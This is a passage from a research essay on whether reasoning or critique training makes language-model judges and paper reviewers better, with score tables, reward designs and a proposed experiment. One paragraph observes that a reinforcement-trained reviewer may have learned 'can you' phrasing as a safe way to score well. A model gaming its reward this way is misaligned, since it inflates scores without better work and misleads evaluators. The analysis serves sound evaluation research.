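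Lin and colleagues reported a similar threshold in 2024, with models above roughly 13 billion parameters beating random guessing. Their scores need some care. The F1 score they used rewards a critic for finding wrong answers, and random guessing earns 50.8. About 51.6% of the answers were wrong, so a critic that called every answer wrong would score approximately

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.516 \times 1}{0.516 + 1} \approx 0.68$$

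or 68 on their scale. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was the only one of the 15 general-purpose models to exceed that, at 86.0. The threshold also has an exception, because Mistral-7B beat guessing with only 7 billion parameters. And Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion, solved slightly more problems than Vicuna-33B but scored 25.8 as a critic against Vicuna's 51.8. Lin and colleagues think the narrow focus of Phi-2's training data may be the reason.

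The studies from 2023 and 2024 predate reasoning models. *Multi-Crit* tested whether thinking still helps large judges. In its main experiment, a judge sees an image, a question and two responses, and decides which response is better on one criterion, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched human ones, without and with thinking.

| Judge | Type of comparison | Open-ended tasks | Reasoning tasks |
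|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Same weights | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Matched pair | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Same weights | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Matched pair | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 |

Thinking helped both smaller judges and made little difference to the larger ones. On reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge with thinking did almost as well as the 32-billion-parameter version without it. A comparison between a small reasoning model and a large standard one could therefore show no difference even though thinking had helped the small model a lot.

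The type of comparison also seems to matter. At 8 billion parameters, the matched pair shows gains of 6 and 14 points, while turning reasoning on in a single set of weights yields gains of only 2 and 4. We'd expect larger gains from matched pairs if they also reflect differences in post-training. But the two comparisons involve different model families, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had more room to improve because it started closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The reasoning tasks also provide only 425 decisions, so differences of two to four points could be due to chance.

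All the judges had to write a detailed justification before deciding, and the prompt asked them to refer to specific elements of the responses. The measured effect is therefore the effect of adding a reasoning trace to a written justification. The benchmark didn't score the justifications.

### Training a model to criticise

Training a model to write critiques can also make it a better critic. Two critics in Lin and colleagues' study were trained this way. One of them, Auto-J, has 13 billion parameters and scored 65.3. Lin and colleagues note that this beats GPT-3.5, but it does so only when GPT-3.5 has to write an analysis first.

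Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger training set for maths in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*. They collected flawed solutions, in some cases by having a model insert a known error into a correct one. GPT-4o, often given a hint about where the error was, then wrote a step-by-step critique of each solution. Another model used each critique in ten attempts to correct the solution, and Xi and colleagues kept the critique only if more than 30% of the attempts succeeded. This left 76,321 critiques.

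One problem in the paper is to find how many positive integers make $x^2 + 4x + 4$ less than 20. The solution rewrites the condition as $(x+2)^2 < 16$ and gives the answer as 5. The critique marks the first step as correct and the second as wrong, because the second should be $(x+2)^2 < 20$, which leaves only $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The critic learned this format, a judgement and a reason for every step, from its training examples.

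*Critique-RL* (2025) replaced the stronger teacher with reinforcement learning. A critic comments on a solution, a second model revises the solution, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revision is correct. On its own, this reward produced lopsided critics. One version learned to leave answers alone, which protected the right ones but left many errors in place. A version with an extra reward for fixing wrong answers became too aggressive and damaged right ones. The solution was to train in two stages, rewarding the critic first for correct verdicts and then for a combination:

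$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + \beta\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

Here $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct, $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the critic judged the original answer correctly, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Neither reward measures the evidence in the critique. A further term limits how far the critic departs from its first-stage behaviour. The method improved Qwen2.5-7B, a standard model, by 9.0 points on familiar tasks and 5.7 on unfamiliar ones.

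In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly to review scientific papers, rewarding each criticism on its merits. They collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions. A criticism counted as sound if its premises were correct, and as substantive if it raised a moderate or serious doubt about a main claim or its central evidence. GPT-5.4 labelled the criticisms, and its labels correlated with those of three experts at 0.62, about as well as the experts' labels did with one another (0.60).

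The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the good criticisms, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward combines precision (the share of a review's criticisms that are both sound and substantive) with recall (the share of the known good criticisms that the review covers). The table gives percentages for 100 test papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

| Reviewer | Thinking | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per review |
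|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Off | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 | 836 |
| PaperCritic-4B | Off | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 | 1,242 |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 19.5 | 34.3 | 19.2 | 503 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 | 873 |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 | 1,258 |

Training in criticism quadrupled the small model's precision, and the trained model, PaperCritic, overtook much larger models running at high reasoning effort. Its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash in F1 could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. GPT-5.4 both did the grading and supplied the training labels, which might favour PaperCritic, but PaperCritic kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading. In a small check, five of seven experts preferred its review to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

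*PaperCritic* also comes closest to testing how turning thinking on or off affects individual criticisms. Ryu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B in both modes. The larger model with thinking on had a precision of 19.5%, compared with 14.8% to 17.5% for the other three combinations of size and mode. Thinking therefore added between two and five points to the larger model's precision, while training added 36 points to PaperCritic-4B's. The larger model's recall was 34.3% with thinking on, and no other combination exceeded 22.6%. In this test, thinking mainly helped the model find more of the serious problems and did much less to weed out bad criticisms.

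These scores measure whether criticisms are true and important, but not whether they cite anything. In a second test, on 50 papers from Kim and colleagues' benchmark of *Nature*-family papers, GPT-5.4 judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by sufficient evidence. The share that passed rose from 34.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 76.3% for PaperCritic-4B, both with thinking off. The 76.3% is probably too high, because AI judges on this benchmark tend to be lenient, but leniency alone is unlikely to explain a doubling. The skill transferred less well to other kinds of review. When reviewing code and contracts, the trained model found more of the known problems, but its precision rose by only about one point.

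Some of the improvement may come from phrasing. After reinforcement learning, 71.9% of PaperCritic-4B's criticisms contained the words "can you", which the fine-tuned model had never used. Criticisms with that phrase were sound more often than those without it, by 15.5 points. A request for evidence makes fewer factual claims than an accusation, so it is harder to get wrong. Asking for evidence may be good reviewing practice, but a model could also learn it as a safe way to score well.

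The choice of reward had large effects. When Ryu and colleagues stopped rewarding recall, precision rose to 65.0% and recall fell to 10.3%. When they stopped rewarding soundness, precision fell to 13.1%. Developers seldom disclose such differences in reward, which could easily outweigh the effect of test-time reasoning in a comparison between two commercial models.

### Length

A longer critique has more opportunities to cite something. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of pointing to a specific place in the paper. A 20-sentence review will contain two references on average and a 40-sentence review four, although the reviewers are equally likely to support what they say. Even the share of reviews with at least one reference rises, from 88% to 98.5%:

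$$P(\text{at least one reference}) = 1 - 0.9^{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences. This is why GPT-5's threefold lead over DeepSeek-V3 in references per review shrank to about 30% per token.

The simplest way to control for length is to measure the share of criticisms that have support, rather than count the references in a review. This corrects for reviews that list more problems, but not for reviews that say more about each one. A 40-word criticism may have no room for the quotation or explanation that would fit in 150 words. Researchers can therefore also require a fixed number of criticisms and a fixed word count for each.

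Ryu and colleagues tried to control for length by keeping at most eight criticisms per review and telling the models without reviewer training to aim for 100 words per criticism and never exceed 132, which matched PaperCritic-4B's typical output. The limit restrained models that wrote long criticisms but couldn't make the others write more. Qwen3-235B used about 63 tokens per criticism, compared with about 156 for PaperCritic-4B. The extra length may have helped PaperCritic-4B's recall, because a criticism had to be at least as specific as the known one to count as a match. A minimum length would have made the comparison fairer, though it might also encourage padding.

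Length is a much smaller problem when comparing Qwen3-235B with thinking on and off. Its reviews averaged 503 tokens with thinking on and 515 with it off, with eight criticisms in both cases. Thinking evidently doesn't have to lengthen the visible critique when the prompt sets a format, even if the hidden trace runs to thousands of tokens.

Controlling for length can hide a real benefit. If thinking helps a model find twelve genuine problems instead of six, its review will be longer because it covers more problems, and cutting both reviews to six criticisms removes that advantage. A study should report results both with and without a fixed length. The unrestricted results show what a user would get, while the restricted results show whether each criticism is better supported.

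### An experiment that could settle it

The experiment would post-train one base model in two ways, using the same questions and the same number of examples. One version would learn only from direct answers, and the other from a mixture of direct answers and reasoning traces, so that its thinking can be switched on and off. Wang and colleagues' three-way training shows that this is practical at 7 billion parameters. The direct-answer version would write critiques with and without a prompt to reason first, and the mixed version would write them with thinking on and off, which fills all four cells of the invented example.

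The experiment should also vary model size and whether the prompt requires a quotation for every criticism. The second base model should have at least 30 billion parameters, because *Multi-Crit* suggests that the effect may disappear at that size. The prompt should vary because PlanJudge showed how far instructions alone can close a gap. Four cells, two sizes and two prompts make 16 conditions. In each, the model would review the same papers and write five criticisms of 80 to 100 words, and a separate run would leave the length open. Some of the papers would contain planted errors, so that researchers know what a review has missed.

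The outcomes should be separate measures, because a single score could hide a trade-off between them:

- the share of criticisms that point to a specific passage, figure or number
- the share that are correct and whose cited passage exists and supports them
- the share of planted errors that the review finds
- the accuracy of the overall verdict
- the number of tokens and reflective words written with thinking off, as a check on leakage

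A program can count references and confirm that quotations exist, but experts should judge whether the evidence supports the criticism. Two experts would rate each criticism, seeing them one at a time in random order, without the reasoning trace or the model's name. A phrase such as "can you" might still give a model away, so another model could first rewrite all the criticisms in a common style, with a check that the content hasn't changed. A few criticisms would include a genuine but irrelevant quotation from the paper being critiqued, to identify raters who are impressed by detail without checking it.

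The number of ratings depends on the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

criticisms. For the invented 65% and 55% with thinking on and off, that is about 370 per condition. Kim and colleagues' scientists needed roughly nine and a half minutes per criticism, so comparing the two modes with two raters each would take around 235 hours of expert time. Detecting the 5-point interaction would take about 3,000 criticisms in each of four conditions, or some 3,800 hours. Both figures are optimistic, because criticisms of the same paper are not independent of one another. A realistic study would probably have experts rate enough to measure the effect of thinking, and use an LLM judge, calibrated against their ratings, for the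 interaction.

If the reasoning-trained model supports more of its criticisms with thinking on than off, at equal length and with little leakage, then test-time reasoning is a cause. If it does equally well in both modes and better than the direct-answer version, training explains the advantage, provided the token counts show that the model stopped reasoning when thinking was off. A gap only when the prompt doesn't ask for quotations would mean that the models differ in how readily they cite evidence, not in their ability to find it.
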